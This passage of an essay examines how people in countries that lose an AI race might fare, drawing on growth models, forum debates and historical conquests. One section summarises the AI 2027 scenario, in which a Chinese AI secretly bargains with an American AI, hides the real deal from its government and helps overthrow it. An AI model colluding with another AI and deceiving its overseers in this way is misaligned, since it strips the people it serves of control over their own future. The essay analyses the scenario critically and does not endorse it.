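A very rich winner would need only a little goodwill. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it makes little difference whether a poor state gives 0.1% of its income in foreign aid or nothing, because 0.1% would not achieve much. For an extremely rich state, 0.1% could be enough to give everybody in the world an excellent life, and it might hardly matter whether the state gave 0.1% or 10%, as long as it gave something.

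They illustrate this with a planner who lets people eat factory-farmed meat because it is cheap. She cares a little about animals, but not enough to make meat expensive for people who are short of money. As the country gets richer, even her slight concern eventually outweighs the cost of banning factory farms. If she did not care about animals at all, that would never happen.

I find this example less reassuring than Bostrom and colleagues do. Americans are among the richest people who have ever lived, and most would say they care about animals, yet the United States still has factory farms. Bostrom and colleagues could reply that Americans are not yet nearly rich enough. That may be right, but then slight goodwill can have no effect for a long time, even as wealth keeps growing.

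In a footnote to *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that whoever controlled the world after a technological explosion would have so much surplus that its division would not seem important. Unless the ruler was "actively a sadist", he could just let people enjoy it. Alexander admits that a lot depends on the ruler not being a sadist, but he thinks Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all meet that condition. He does not think that replacing one of them with another is worth much risk to human survival. He also doubts that AI will improve fast enough to produce such a ruler.

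Some gifts would cost the winner almost nothing. If its AI designed a cure for a disease, the winner could let other countries copy the design and still have it. Drexler expects goods that can be shared this way to become more important. The winner would still have to pay for any factories, houses or energy it gave away.

The winner might also want people to accept its rule as legitimate, since a government can prefer gratitude to grudging obedience even when obedience is guaranteed. Bostrom and colleagues describe a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. The race exposes her to the risk of extinction without asking her, so she has a claim to some of the benefits if it goes well. The winner would find this argument hard to answer, and might accept her claim if it cared about its reputation. But a ruler whom machines kept in power would not need that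 reputation, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that members of such a regime could take more of the country's wealth for themselves.

### Whether it would share in practice

Sharing would be cheap for a winner, but that doesn't show that the winner would share. The simplest reason to doubt it is that the winner might not care. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, and most of them have never met it, though many people in poor countries still die of diseases that are cheap to prevent. But rich countries do give something, and in the two-bloc example, a winner that gave just a third of one percent of its income would raise the losers' income more than sixfold. So the losers could do very well even if the winner gave no larger a share of its income than donors do now, provided that it did not exclude its former enemies.

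The winner might also want to reinvest the money before sharing it. If a robot economy doubled in size every year, anything reinvested at the start would be worth about 1,000 times as much after ten years, so a winner that wanted to grow as fast as possible would have a reason to delay helping the losers. The wait could be especially hard for them if AI had already taken their jobs. In the long run, though, the cost of looking after them would be trivial. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that humanity could reach at least a billion billion stars. A ruler expanding to all of them could easily afford to feed eight billion people on one planet, though supporting them would cost him more if he also wanted the land they lived on.

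A winner could also change its mind, and a footnote in Drexler's essay makes this more worrying. He notes that most people would be much more eager to double their present income than to double an enormous windfall, and he says it is important to his argument that leaders face a single decision about the whole expansion. A leader looking ahead from today's income might think 99% of a vast fortune hardly better than half. Once he has the fortune, he may consider each further division of it afresh, and 1% of the total will be 20 times what his whole bloc used to earn. If nobody can hold him to what he promised when he was poorer, he may decide that he promised too much.

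Drexler accepts that abundance would not settle everything. In the talk he imagines a future in which billionaires stay at the top by building starships, while the poorest people own only orbital spacecraft. He thinks it would be harder to let people keep their relative status while also preventing oppression. The essay adds that the value people place on "power over others" remains a problem. He believes that purely defensive technology could protect the weaker side even when resources are very unequal, but he leaves the case for this to other work. His argument offers little to losers who have already lost the means to defend themselves.

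Spite is the motive that wealth does least to weaken. A spiteful winner would refuse to share even if sharing cost it nothing, because it would want the losers to be poor. A commenter on *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries that asked, for example, whether they would create a system that made "deserving people feel unbearable pain forever". About 16 to 19% of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14% of Americans consistently agreed with such statements. The commenter warned that online surveys are unreliable on questions this abstract. Wanting to punish the wicked is also different from wanting to punish foreigners. Still, if even a few percent of people sincerely hold such views, we can't safely assume that no future ruler will be one of them.

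### A future dominated by the CCP

The post's author, who is not American and describes their view as fairly utilitarian, tries to work out how good the world would be if the CCP won. They tentatively expect the average person to be fairly well off, perhaps better off than many pessimists suggest.

One reason is that a completely secure CCP might relax its repression, though the author is far from confident about this. Another is that superintelligence might make central planning work. It could process information as well as a market, or nearly as well, and should avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward, which would also make the losers safer.

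The author also thinks the persecution of minorities would count for little in the long run, because most of the trillions of people in a CCP-led future would be culturally Chinese. Minorities might be few because the state had assimilated them, possibly by brutal means. The argument may make sense to someone adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, but it does not help a Tibetan or a Uyghur who is alive now. The prediction of fairly high average welfare has the same limit. If the average covers mainly future Chinese people, it could be high even if every living American were miserable. So the post gives some reason to think a CCP victory would not produce a miserable world, but much less reason to think the people the CCP defeated would be happy.

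The author worries most about the loss of moral progress. The best possible future might require ideas that nobody has had yet, and a pluralistic society seems more likely to discover them and take them seriously than one in which a few party leaders hold all the power. The author credits the West with most of the recent widening of concern to include women, ethnic minorities and animals, and blames the CCP's system of government rather than Chinese culture, because Taiwan shares much of that culture and is far more liberal. The difference between a pretty good future and an excellent one could be astronomically large, and the author concludes that an American lead would be better.

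Most of that loss would fall on people not yet born. A citizen who cares deeply about the distant future might therefore have a high *e* even if she expected to live very well under the CCP. One who cares mainly about herself and her children would have much less reason to mind, except that she might be unhappy in a society where nobody could try out new ideas.

Several commenters thought the post was too kind to the West. One pointed out that the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment is much more common there. This commenter doubted that Western government would survive AGI wherever the transition began, and leaned slightly towards a CCP-dominated future, but called both futures incredibly risky. Another asked whether the United States would still be a liberal democracy by then. The author agreed this was a real risk, but preferred a country that might become autocratic to one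 that already was.

Another commenter objected that the post treats the CCP's present values as permanent, even though the outlook of China's leaders has changed massively several times in the past century. The author replied that the party could use superintelligence to lock its values in. Both could be right, since a CCP that won tomorrow might change a great deal unless its leaders used AI to prevent it.

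One commenter also argued that a communist party would be more likely than American technology companies to spread the benefits of AGI widely. The author was less sure. They thought the CCP would probably provide for its people even when they were no longer economically useful, but suspected that people without political power would find it harder to get the state to look after them. Neither discussed foreigners, who also have no vote in China and have less claim on the party than its own citizens do.

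### What happens to China's people in AI 2027

AI 2027, a detailed scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, imagines the opposite result in one of its two endings. The United States slows down just enough to make its AI safe, then wins. China's AI, DeepCent-2, has goals of its own, and in July 2028 it secretly approaches the American AI, Safer-4. DeepCent-2 regards the Chinese population as an "annoying impediment" and is happy to betray them. It lets Safer-4 do more or less what it likes on Earth in return for a share of the resources in space. For a few percent more, it would help replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state.

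The two AIs then design a public peace treaty and a third AI whose main purpose is to enforce the real bargain. Both countries install the third AI on their chips, believing that it enforces the treaty. Safer-4 tells the White House everything. DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese government only about the public treaty, so China's leaders agree to give up control of their country without knowing it.

For ordinary Chinese people the next few years are peaceful and increasingly prosperous. By 2029 basic incomes and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries, although inequality is much greater than before. In about 2030 large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress them. A bloodless coup follows, with help from drones, and then elections. The AIs on both sides have been planning this for years. Similar things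 happen elsewhere, and countries join a federal world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

This is a very mild defeat. Nobody invades China, its people become rich, and they get to vote for the first time. But they have no say in the bargain that decides who owns most of the universe, and they could not reverse it if they found out. Safer-4 aims to fill space with "utopian colony worlds populated by Americans and their allies", and it is unclear whether that includes the Chinese. Americans who like this ending might feel differently if China's AI had arranged a coup in Washington and then allowed elections there under a world government run from Beijing.

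The scenario in AI 2027 is weak evidence that a winner would share. It says in one sentence that foreign aid ends poverty, but doesn't explain why Americans, who have just seen many of their own jobs disappear, decide to pay for it. AI 2027 also describes this ending as a forecast, not a recommendation, and calls the ending's technical assumptions optimistic. It leaves open whether the small committee that controls Safer-4 gives up its power. If the committee doesn't, Americans would be no more self-governing than the Chinese.

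### Allies who depend on the winner

A country allied with the winner can also lose its independence. In AI 2027, the United States keeps its allies quiet by showing them obsolete models, and they are furious when they find out. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) considers what would happen to middle powers such as Britain or Japan, which have little chance of winning the race themselves. One of their options, which it calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with a superpower and hope that it wins.

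An ally's bet on a superpower succeeds only if the superpower develops superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war. If each of these had a 60% chance given the ones before it, an invented figure, all three would happen only about 22% of the time. Even then, the ally would have no recourse against anything its protector did, including violating its sovereignty. A British citizen would therefore have less to gain from an American victory than an American would, though she might still strongly prefer it to a Chinese one.

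Some allies have more to bargain with. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea make things that advanced chips depend on, and could delay a superpower's AI programme by withholding them. But the superpowers are likely to build their own supply chains within several years, so this bargaining power may be temporary.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) gives a more hopeful example, the United Arab Emirates, which depends on American technology but used its money, energy and location to negotiate access to advanced models. The paper calls it a valued partner and "not a vassal state". *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, says that nearly every country has to choose between forms of "managed dependency", but that most can get AI good enough for their purposes without building the best models. Both descriptions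 fit a world in which the United States still needs partners and has a serious competitor. The Emirates would have a much weaker bargaining position if America had all the capital and energy it wanted and China could no longer offer an alternative.

In Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion*, Tom Davidson says he thinks the United States might end up producing 99% of the world's output, up from about a quarter today. Everyone else's share would fall from roughly 75% to 1%, so world output would have to grow 75-fold for the rest of the world to avoid getting poorer. If it grew 1,000-fold, the rest of the world's income would rise about 13-fold. Davidson accepts that people in the middle powers could be very rich in absolute terms while their countries had little economic power, but he wants to make sure that they would also be free.

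He proposes that middle powers use their leverage while they have it. They should help the United States beat China, and in return demand access to the best AI for their companies and armed forces. If the United States refused, they should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they might insist on kill switches that let them destroy American data centres if the United States cut them off.

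If this failed, they would need a promise that held even when they had no leverage left. Davidson suggests that the United States should build a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. America could still outgrow them but not conquer them. He thinks America might agree because it does not particularly want to conquer its allies, and in exchange they would cooperate and leave its data centres alone.

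The promise would be binding, though, only if the United States had no way to break it, whether by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a more powerful one or sending soldiers to the data centres. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to a machine, which many Americans would consider insane, as Davidson acknowledges. It would also be very hard for an ally to check that the promise was binding. Inspecting how the AI was trained would not be enough, because the ally would need to know who would win if the American government and its own AI fought.

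Davidson expects any such transfer of power to be gradual, with no clear moment when the promise became unbreakable. Meanwhile, the allies would lose leverage as the United States pulled ahead. He therefore wants them to start now with smaller demands, such as to see the rules that govern powerful AI in the American government and to have military AI obey international law.

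## The case that the losers would be left poor without being conquered

A country that led in AI might leave other countries poorer than itself without ever threatening them. If its economy grew much faster than theirs and it chose not to share the gains, they would have to live on whatever they could still make or sell. A schoolteacher in one of those countries would keep her vote, but her government might no longer have the money to pay her.

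Economists and forecasters have worked out in some detail how such a gap could open, but they have paid much less attention to how people in the countries left behind would live. A country can fall very far behind others without getting poorer.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

Davidson makes this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative and tentative. Economies have lately doubled about every 30 years. If the American economy is eight times as big as the British one today and both grow at the same steady rate, it will still be eight times as big in a hundred years.

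AGI might break this pattern if robots could also do physical work. A country could then use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger, which economists call superexponential growth. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth that much, as Davidson acknowledges. He illustrates the idea with this formula:

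*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k* times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose country A starts with an output of 2 and country B with 1. By the time B has grown by half, A has tripled and is four times B's size. Soon afterwards, A reaches 100 while B is still below 2. The formula soon gives infinite output, which is impossible, but Davidson thinks it plausible that an economy at the limits of technology could double in weeks.

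The formula treats each country as a closed economy, but countries trade, so the relevant unit is the trading bloc. If everyone outside the United States had the same technology and traded with one another, they would start with three quarters of world output and outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of the world's output. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. China might also pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

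But no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, among many other things, and the United States would need years to replace them all. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its economy then doubled every year, it would recover in less than two years, so it might accept the loss. It could also get trade terms that protected its lead by threatening to stop trading.

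An alliance might hesitate to do this, because a majority of its members could later outgrow the minority in the same way. Davidson suggests that a shared ideology might hold the alliance together. A single country faces less risk of this, since its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

Even a single company might conceivably outgrow the rest of the world, though Davidson thinks this unlikely. If it had $1 trillion of machines that copied themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion of them nine months later, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. If that happened, the citizens of the company's home country would be among the losers too.

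### Whether the others could copy the leader

Copying a technology is usually easier than inventing it. In the twentieth century Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting methods that already existed. AI has spread in a similar way. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that answers better if it reasons for longer, the company published a graph of the improvement. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Once a company sells access to a model, rivals can train on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

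To prevent this, the leader's government would have to stop its own companies from making many profitable sales. That would make the country poorer in the short run, and if that country were the United States, it would also be shutting out other democracies. Davidson can imagine a small group blocking these sales after a coup, with obedient AI running the economy. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, in which case the losers would be people in China and Russia.

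Davidson also expects much of the new production to happen outside the leading country, because most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. German workers might follow instructions from American AI to convert a car factory to make robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. A single AI company could charge a monopoly price and take most of it, but the German government could still tax what the factories produced.

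One objection is that copying might be too slow. If AI made progress 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress, so a new robot that took German engineers six months to understand would be obsolete before they could copy it. Spies would be of little use if no human knew the secrets. The Germans could copy faster with AI, but only if their own models were not too far behind, or if the leader sold good models to people who wanted to copy its products.

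A leader could also make its advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, such as the sun's energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of the world economy might claim 90% of the energy in the solar system. Even if other countries then copied all its machines, they would lack the energy to run as many. People alive today would hardly notice the loss, since they do not use that energy now.

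Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader probably could outgrow everyone else, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He does not know whether it would make that effort.

### When a lead feeds on itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), of the research organisation RAND, modelled a contest between a leading bloc and a follower. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps widening by itself until no policy would let the follower restore the balance. A leader with this advantage would be able to dominate, whether or not it wanted to.

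The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in the quality of its AI, in how widely it uses AI, and in hardware. The gaps tend to shrink as the follower copies the leader and the leader runs out of easy places to use AI. But wider use also produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI is worth using more widely. Let *β* be the strength of the first of these effects and *ρ* the strength of the second. Let *a* and *b* be the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. If hardware is plentiful and AI does not improve itself, the lead keeps growing when:

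*βρ* > *ab*

If both gaps would otherwise close at 20% a year, *ab* is 0.04, and the lead grows once *β* and *ρ* are both above 0.2. That means the leader has to learn from using its AI faster than the follower can catch up.

A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first but can later protect its lead, because a leader that spends its extra income on chips and data centres can add capacity faster than a poorer follower. A lead can also grow because AI improves itself, as Amodei expects.

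Nobody knows how strong these effects would be, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader started with an advantage that lasted between 3 and 24 months. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half. The table averages the two halves and shows how the runs divided over 20 years.

| Leader's head start | Gap tends to close | Gap tends to grow but stays below 100-fold | Leader becomes 100 times richer |
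|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

In the middle column's runs, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed.

These shares depend on the range of settings Sytsma chose, so they should not be read as probabilities. The self-improvement setting ranged from −0.3 to 0.5, with every value equally likely. Any value above zero means that a lead in AI quality helps the leader get further ahead, so about five runs in eight, or 2,500, assumed self-improving AI. The leader became 100 times richer in 1,942 of those runs, or 78%, but in only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so, about 5%. The results give good reason to think that self-improving AI could produce an enormous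 gap, but they are not evidence about whether AI will improve itself that way.

Self-improvement would also make it much harder for the follower to recover. Sytsma tested a scenario in which the follower waited until the leader was five times richer and then tried hard to hold back the leader's AI and hardware. This prevented a 100-fold gap within 20 years in only about 12% of the cases with self-improving AI, compared with 93% of the cases without it.

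### Falling behind without getting poorer

A 100-fold gap in Sytsma's model could leave the follower richer or poorer than before, because the model tracks only the ratio between the two blocs. Suppose they start with equal incomes and the follower's grows by 2% a year. The leader's must then grow by about 28% a year to be 100 times larger after 20 years, and the follower ends up almost 50% richer than it began. If the follower's income instead shrinks by 2% a year, the leader's needs to grow by only 23% a year, and the follower ends up a third poorer. In Davidson's formula, the smaller country always gets richer, however far it falls behind.

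Europe has already fallen behind in this sense. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, the European Union's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025. Europeans are still much richer than they were in 1980.

The paper takes its title from the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. In 1800 output per person in Mali was roughly a fifth of Britain's, and today it is roughly a twenty-fifth. Malians are better off than their ancestors were in 1800, but many are still very poor, and eventual gains do little for people who die before receiving them.

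In 2026, a grantmaker who works on growth in poor countries published a model of what a similar delay might cost with AI. In his central case, the leading economies take 15 years to automate nearly all work and then grow by about 18% a year. Developing countries other than China go through the same change ten years later. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

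The losers would still be far richer than they are today, because by then they would have completed the same 15-year takeoff. But they would have missed a decade of growth at close to 18% a year, enough to multiply income about fivefold. The model's author expects everyone to gain enormously in the end, but for someone who is 60 when the takeoff begins, a ten-year delay could last for much of the rest of her life.

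Low wages are one reason to expect a delay. A robot that costs $50,000 a year would save money for an employer in Seattle who pays a worker $65,000, but not for one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who might pay $2,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest on loans and often have unreliable electricity.

Even so, a fixed delay of ten years may be too hopeful, as the model's author admits. Some countries have still not fully adopted electricity. The countries that did catch up, such as South Korea, mostly began by using cheap labour to make goods for export, and robots in rich countries could take over that work.

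### How the losers could end up poorer than today

A country that the leader ignored completely would still have its farms, factories and skills. Its people could keep growing food, teaching children and treating the sick with the technology they already had. Being denied a cure for cancer that existed abroad would be terrible, but the losers would become poorer than they are today only if they lost something they now have.

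Losing trade is the most obvious way a country could become poor without being conquered. In Davidson's example of a sudden break in trade, output falls to a third of its previous level everywhere. If pay fell in proportion, an American schoolteacher on $60,000 would have to live on $20,000, and a garment worker in Bangladesh might go hungry. Davidson expects output to recover as growth resumes, but a country without advanced AI would have to rebuild its supply chains at human speed, which could take many years.

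A country could also lose its export markets without any embargo. Bangladesh earns most of its export income from clothes, and uses the money to buy fuel, raw cotton and machinery. If robots abroad could sew shirts more cheaply, Bangladesh would have much less to spend on imports. Many of those imports would also get cheaper, which might make up for some of the loss, but only if the country still had something to sell. Countries that rely on cheap labour for their exports would fare worse than those with copper or lithium, which might do very well because the leader would need materials for its robots.

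Access to AI might itself push wages down. Employers have little reason to pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. If the $50,000 robot halved in price every three years, it would undercut the worker in Lilongwe after about 14 years. Wages might keep falling until they no longer covered food and shelter, even as the country's total output rose. Sytsma notes that if AI could replace human labour completely, people's welfare would depend on what they owned and what governments gave them.

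People whom no employer wanted could still work for one another. A jobless farmer could trade vegetables for a jobless barber's haircuts, and they might live roughly as people did before AGI. But the farmer would need land, and the owners of the machines might want it too. If a foreign company offered ten times what a field could earn from crops, the landowner would sell and become rich. His tenants would lose their work, and food might cost them more. The same could happen with water, gas and electricity. A government could tax these sales and share out the money, if it wanted to and the leader did not punish it.

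A country might also come to depend on the leader's AI and then lose access to it. If its hospitals, banks and power grid all ran on American models, and Washington switched them off during a dispute, the country could not easily return to its old methods, because many of the people who used to do the work would have retired or forgotten how. A country that had never used the AI would be safer from this.

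### The intelligence curse

Even a wealthy country might let its people become poor. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful institutions look after people mostly because the institutions benefit from it. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Technology companies give their engineers free meals and do their laundry because skilled engineers can leave for a competitor. People whose work is valuable can demand better treatment by threatening to strike or quit.

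AGI would take away this bargaining power. Drago and Laine use teachers as an example of a job that people might always want a human to do. But a government that earned its money by taxing AI companies would have no financial reason to fund schools, and parents without jobs couldn't pay teachers themselves.

The argument is modelled on the resource curse, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler who can sell oil abroad has less need for healthy, educated taxpayers. Drago and Laine put the value of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's untapped minerals at more than $24 trillion, yet about 73.5% of the country's people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

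The resource curse is far from universal. Norway has saved more than $300,000 of oil wealth for each of its citizens. Congo has suffered years of war, which would have made it poor even without minerals. Poor countries also tend to depend on natural resources partly because they have few other industries, so some of the link between resources and poverty may exist because poverty causes dependence on resources.

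A comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, which Drago and Laine quote, shows how much can depend on the ruler. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of just over $8,000 a person, and a single autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s onwards. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

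Eibl and Hertog think that autocrats with oil money are more generous when they fear a revolt. Other research suggests that countries which were already fairly democratic when they found oil avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere. Drago and Laine accept this evidence but do not find it very reassuring. Few countries are as well governed as Norway, and surveillance and armed drones could leave autocrats with no revolt to fear. Saudi Arabia also has a reason to develop other industries because demand for oil may fall, but a state living off AI would lack that reason because AI would keep getting better.

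There is no direct evidence for the intelligence curse, because no country yet lives on income from AI. Existing welfare states are evidence against its strongest form. They spend large sums on pensioners and on people too disabled to work, most of whom will never pay the money back in taxes. However, many of these people and their families vote. This suggests that democracy can protect people who are no longer economically useful, but it gives people in autocracies little reason to expect the same protection.

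The curse would also affect some losers more than others. A government without AI would get no income from it, so it would still need workers to tax and would have much the same reasons as now to run schools. People would be more likely to end up poor in the winning country, or in a losing country whose government lived on taxes from foreign robot factories.

### If AI is an ordinary technology

Falling behind in these ways is much more worrying if AI transforms economies faster than earlier technologies did. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that if AI is only as important as electricity or cars, it makes little sense to worry about losing a race. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country now has electric power. Karl Benz and Henry Ford did not stop Toyota from making cars. Similarly, a country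 two years behind in AI would have slightly worse AI, and it could steal or copy what it lacked.

Alexander makes an exception for AI that improves itself so fast that whoever is six months ahead gets starships and nuclear fusion overnight. But he thinks nobody could keep control of an AI that changed so quickly. If he is right, winning the race would be least likely to help in the situation where the race mattered most.

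His examples all come from developed countries. Hundreds of millions of people, most of them in Africa, still have no electricity, nearly 150 years after Edison's light bulb. A technology can spread widely and still fail to reach some people in their lifetimes. But it probably would not have helped them much if a German rival had beaten Edison. They lack electricity because they are poor, and they would have been poor either way.

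The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence, and notes that private investors put more than $470 billion into American AI between 2013 and 2024, compared with roughly $50 billion in the whole European Union. But it leaves AGI out of its main analysis, and most of the forecasts it lists are modest. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by 0.9 to 1.6% over ten years, and Goldman Sachs expects a 7% rise worldwide. A paper from the Bank for International Settlements gives estimates of up to 45% for the United States. The council also cites Robin Hanson's much higher estimate that the economy would grow by 45% every year if AI could do every human task.

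These forecasts imply very different values of *e*, the measure of how bad losing is. Suppose again that the schoolteacher thinks staying alive on her present income is worth as much as 20 doublings of it. If defeat would leave her income unchanged, her *e* is about 0.005 if victory would raise it by 7%, and about 0.03 if victory would raise it by 45%. Both values are far below the 0.27 that favoured racing in the earlier example.

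In Drexler's example of 1,000-fold growth, victory would make her nearly 2,000 times richer. Her *e* would then be about 0.35 even if defeat left her exactly as she is now, and only about 0.4 if defeat cut her income to a third. Most of her loss on this scale is the wealth she would have gained by winning. But if defeat made her so poor that she starved, her *e* would be about 1.

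## How victors have treated the defeated

Victors have exterminated, enslaved and taxed the people they defeated, and have also paid to rebuild their cities. Most of the futures writers on AI predict for the losers resemble what has already happened to some conquered people, although no victor has yet kept a whole nation in comfort without needing its work. The figures below are rough, especially for the Taínos of Puerto Rico and the Congolese, because nobody took a census before Europeans arrived.

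| Defeated people | Deaths | Work and income | Political rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melians, 416 BC | Nearly all the captured men | Slavery for women and children | None |
| Taínos of Puerto Rico, 1505–1530 | Population down from about 60,000 to 1,500 | Forced labour, much of it panning for gold | None |
| Congolese, 1880–1920 | Perhaps half the population | Forced labour gathering rubber | None |
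| Poles under Germany, 1939–1945 | About one in six | Forced labour and severe hunger | None |
| French under Germany, 1940–1944 | About one in 70, soldiers included | Loss of a third or more of output by 1943 | A government of their own, but no elections |
| Poles under Soviet dominance, 1945–1989 | Tens of thousands, mostly before 1956 | Output per person slightly more than doubled, 1950–1989 | One-party rule |
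| West Germans after 1945 | Few killings, but severe hunger at first | Output per person tripled, 1950–1973 | National elections from 1949 |
| Japanese after 1945 | Few killings, but severe hunger at first | Output per person up nearly sixfold, 1950–1973 | National elections from 1946 |

These outcomes vary so widely that an average would not help the schoolteacher in the losing country. She would need to know what the victor wanted from people like her and what might restrain it.

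### Destroying people who were no threat

In 416 BC, during its long war with Sparta, Athens sent a fleet to the small neutral island of Melos and demanded that it submit. According to the historian Thucydides, the Athenians argued that leaving Melos alone would make them look weak to the cities they already ruled. They did not claim that Melos was dangerous. The Melians refused and held out for some months. After they surrendered, the Athenians killed the grown men they had captured, sold the women and children as slaves and sent 500 settlers to take the land.

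When Athens conquered Melos in 416 BC, it killed the men it captured and enslaved the women and children, to intimidate the rest of its empire. A state that had already secured its dominance would have less need to frighten anyone, but one that was still establishing it might act much as Athens did.

Carthage is a more worrying case, because it had lived peacefully under Roman dominance for half a century. When Rome defeated Carthage in 201 BC, it left the city standing but took most of its fleet, demanded 10,000 talents of silver over 50 years and forbade it to make war without Roman permission. Carthage became rich again on these terms. Then it fought a neighbour without permission, and in 149 BC Rome declared war.

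The Carthaginians tried to surrender to Rome. They sent 300 children as hostages and, according to the ancient historian Appian, handed over armour for 200,000 men and about 2,000 catapults. The Roman consuls then told them for the first time that they must abandon their city and move ten miles from the sea. The Carthaginians refused, made new weapons and held out for three years. In 146 BC the Romans burned the city and enslaved about 50,000 survivors.

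Historians disagree about why Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC. Many Romans feared that Carthage would recover, and some commanders wanted glory and plunder. Rome had also beaten Macedon and the Seleucid kingdom since 201 BC, so its victims had no power of equal size to turn to. Rome destroyed the Greek city of Corinth in 146 BC as well.

A victor that controlled the world's chips and data centres would have less need than Rome did to destroy a city to keep it weak. But Rome destroyed Carthage even after the Carthaginians had given up their weapons and done nearly everything it asked.

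### German rule in the east and the west

During the Second World War, Germany treated some of the countries it conquered very differently from others. In 1941 and 1942, SS planners drew up Generalplan Ost, a set of proposals for emptying much of Poland, Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic states over about 30 years and resettling the land with Germans. One version would have sent about 31 million people to Siberia. A separate scheme, the Hunger Plan, was meant to feed the German army with Ukrainian grain by cutting off food to Soviet cities. Officials who discussed it before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 expected tens of millions of people to starve.

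Germany never held enough territory long enough to carry out either plan in full, but it besieged Leningrad, where about a million civilians died, and it starved its prisoners. German forces captured more than three million Soviet soldiers in 1941, and about two million of them were dead by February 1942.

When Germany failed to win quickly, it ran short of workers. Its ministries wanted prisoners for farms and factories, and the death rate among prisoners fell. But Germany still killed Jews whose labour it needed. In November 1943 the SS shot about 42,000 Jewish forced labourers near Lublin in two days, although many of them were working for the German war effort. About half of the Poles who died in the war were Jewish, and roughly nine in ten of Poland's Jews died.

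In the west, Germany mainly wanted production from the countries it occupied. The political scientist Peter Liberman used these occupations as one of his main cases in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), which concludes that a conqueror who is ruthless enough can still profit from a modern industrial society. Modern economies produce far more than their people need to survive, so there is more to take, and their banks, railways and central records make it easier to take. Many scholars had thought conquest would not pay because educated and patriotic people would refuse to work for an invader, but most people cooperated because they had jobs and families to protect.

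Germany charged France 20 million Reichsmarks a day for the cost of its own occupation, at an exchange rate that made the bill much larger, and used the money to buy French goods. By 1943 these payments amounted to a third or more of what France produced, and Germany was also conscripting French workers for its factories. Germany treated Denmark less harshly. The Danes supplied butter and bacon that Germany wanted, and they kept their own government until August 1943. In March of that year they held a parliamentary election in which the Danish Nazis won about 2% of the vote.

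Nazi Germany treated the people it defeated very differently from one country to another. A schoolteacher in Warsaw in 1939 had good reason to fear for her life, because the Germans were shooting tens of thousands of educated Poles, including teachers. In Paris, if she wasn't Jewish, she would probably have gone on teaching, though hungry and careful about what she said. In Copenhagen, she could still have voted in 1943. The Nazis thought Slavs were an inferior race and Danes close relatives, and they wanted to settle Germans in the east but not in France or Denmark.

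Liberman's findings are less relevant to a victor with advanced AI, because it could produce most of what it wanted for less than it would cost to seize. The losers might therefore escape the kind of exploitation France suffered, but they would also have no equivalent of Denmark's butter to offer in exchange for being left alone.

### Disease and dispossession in the Americas

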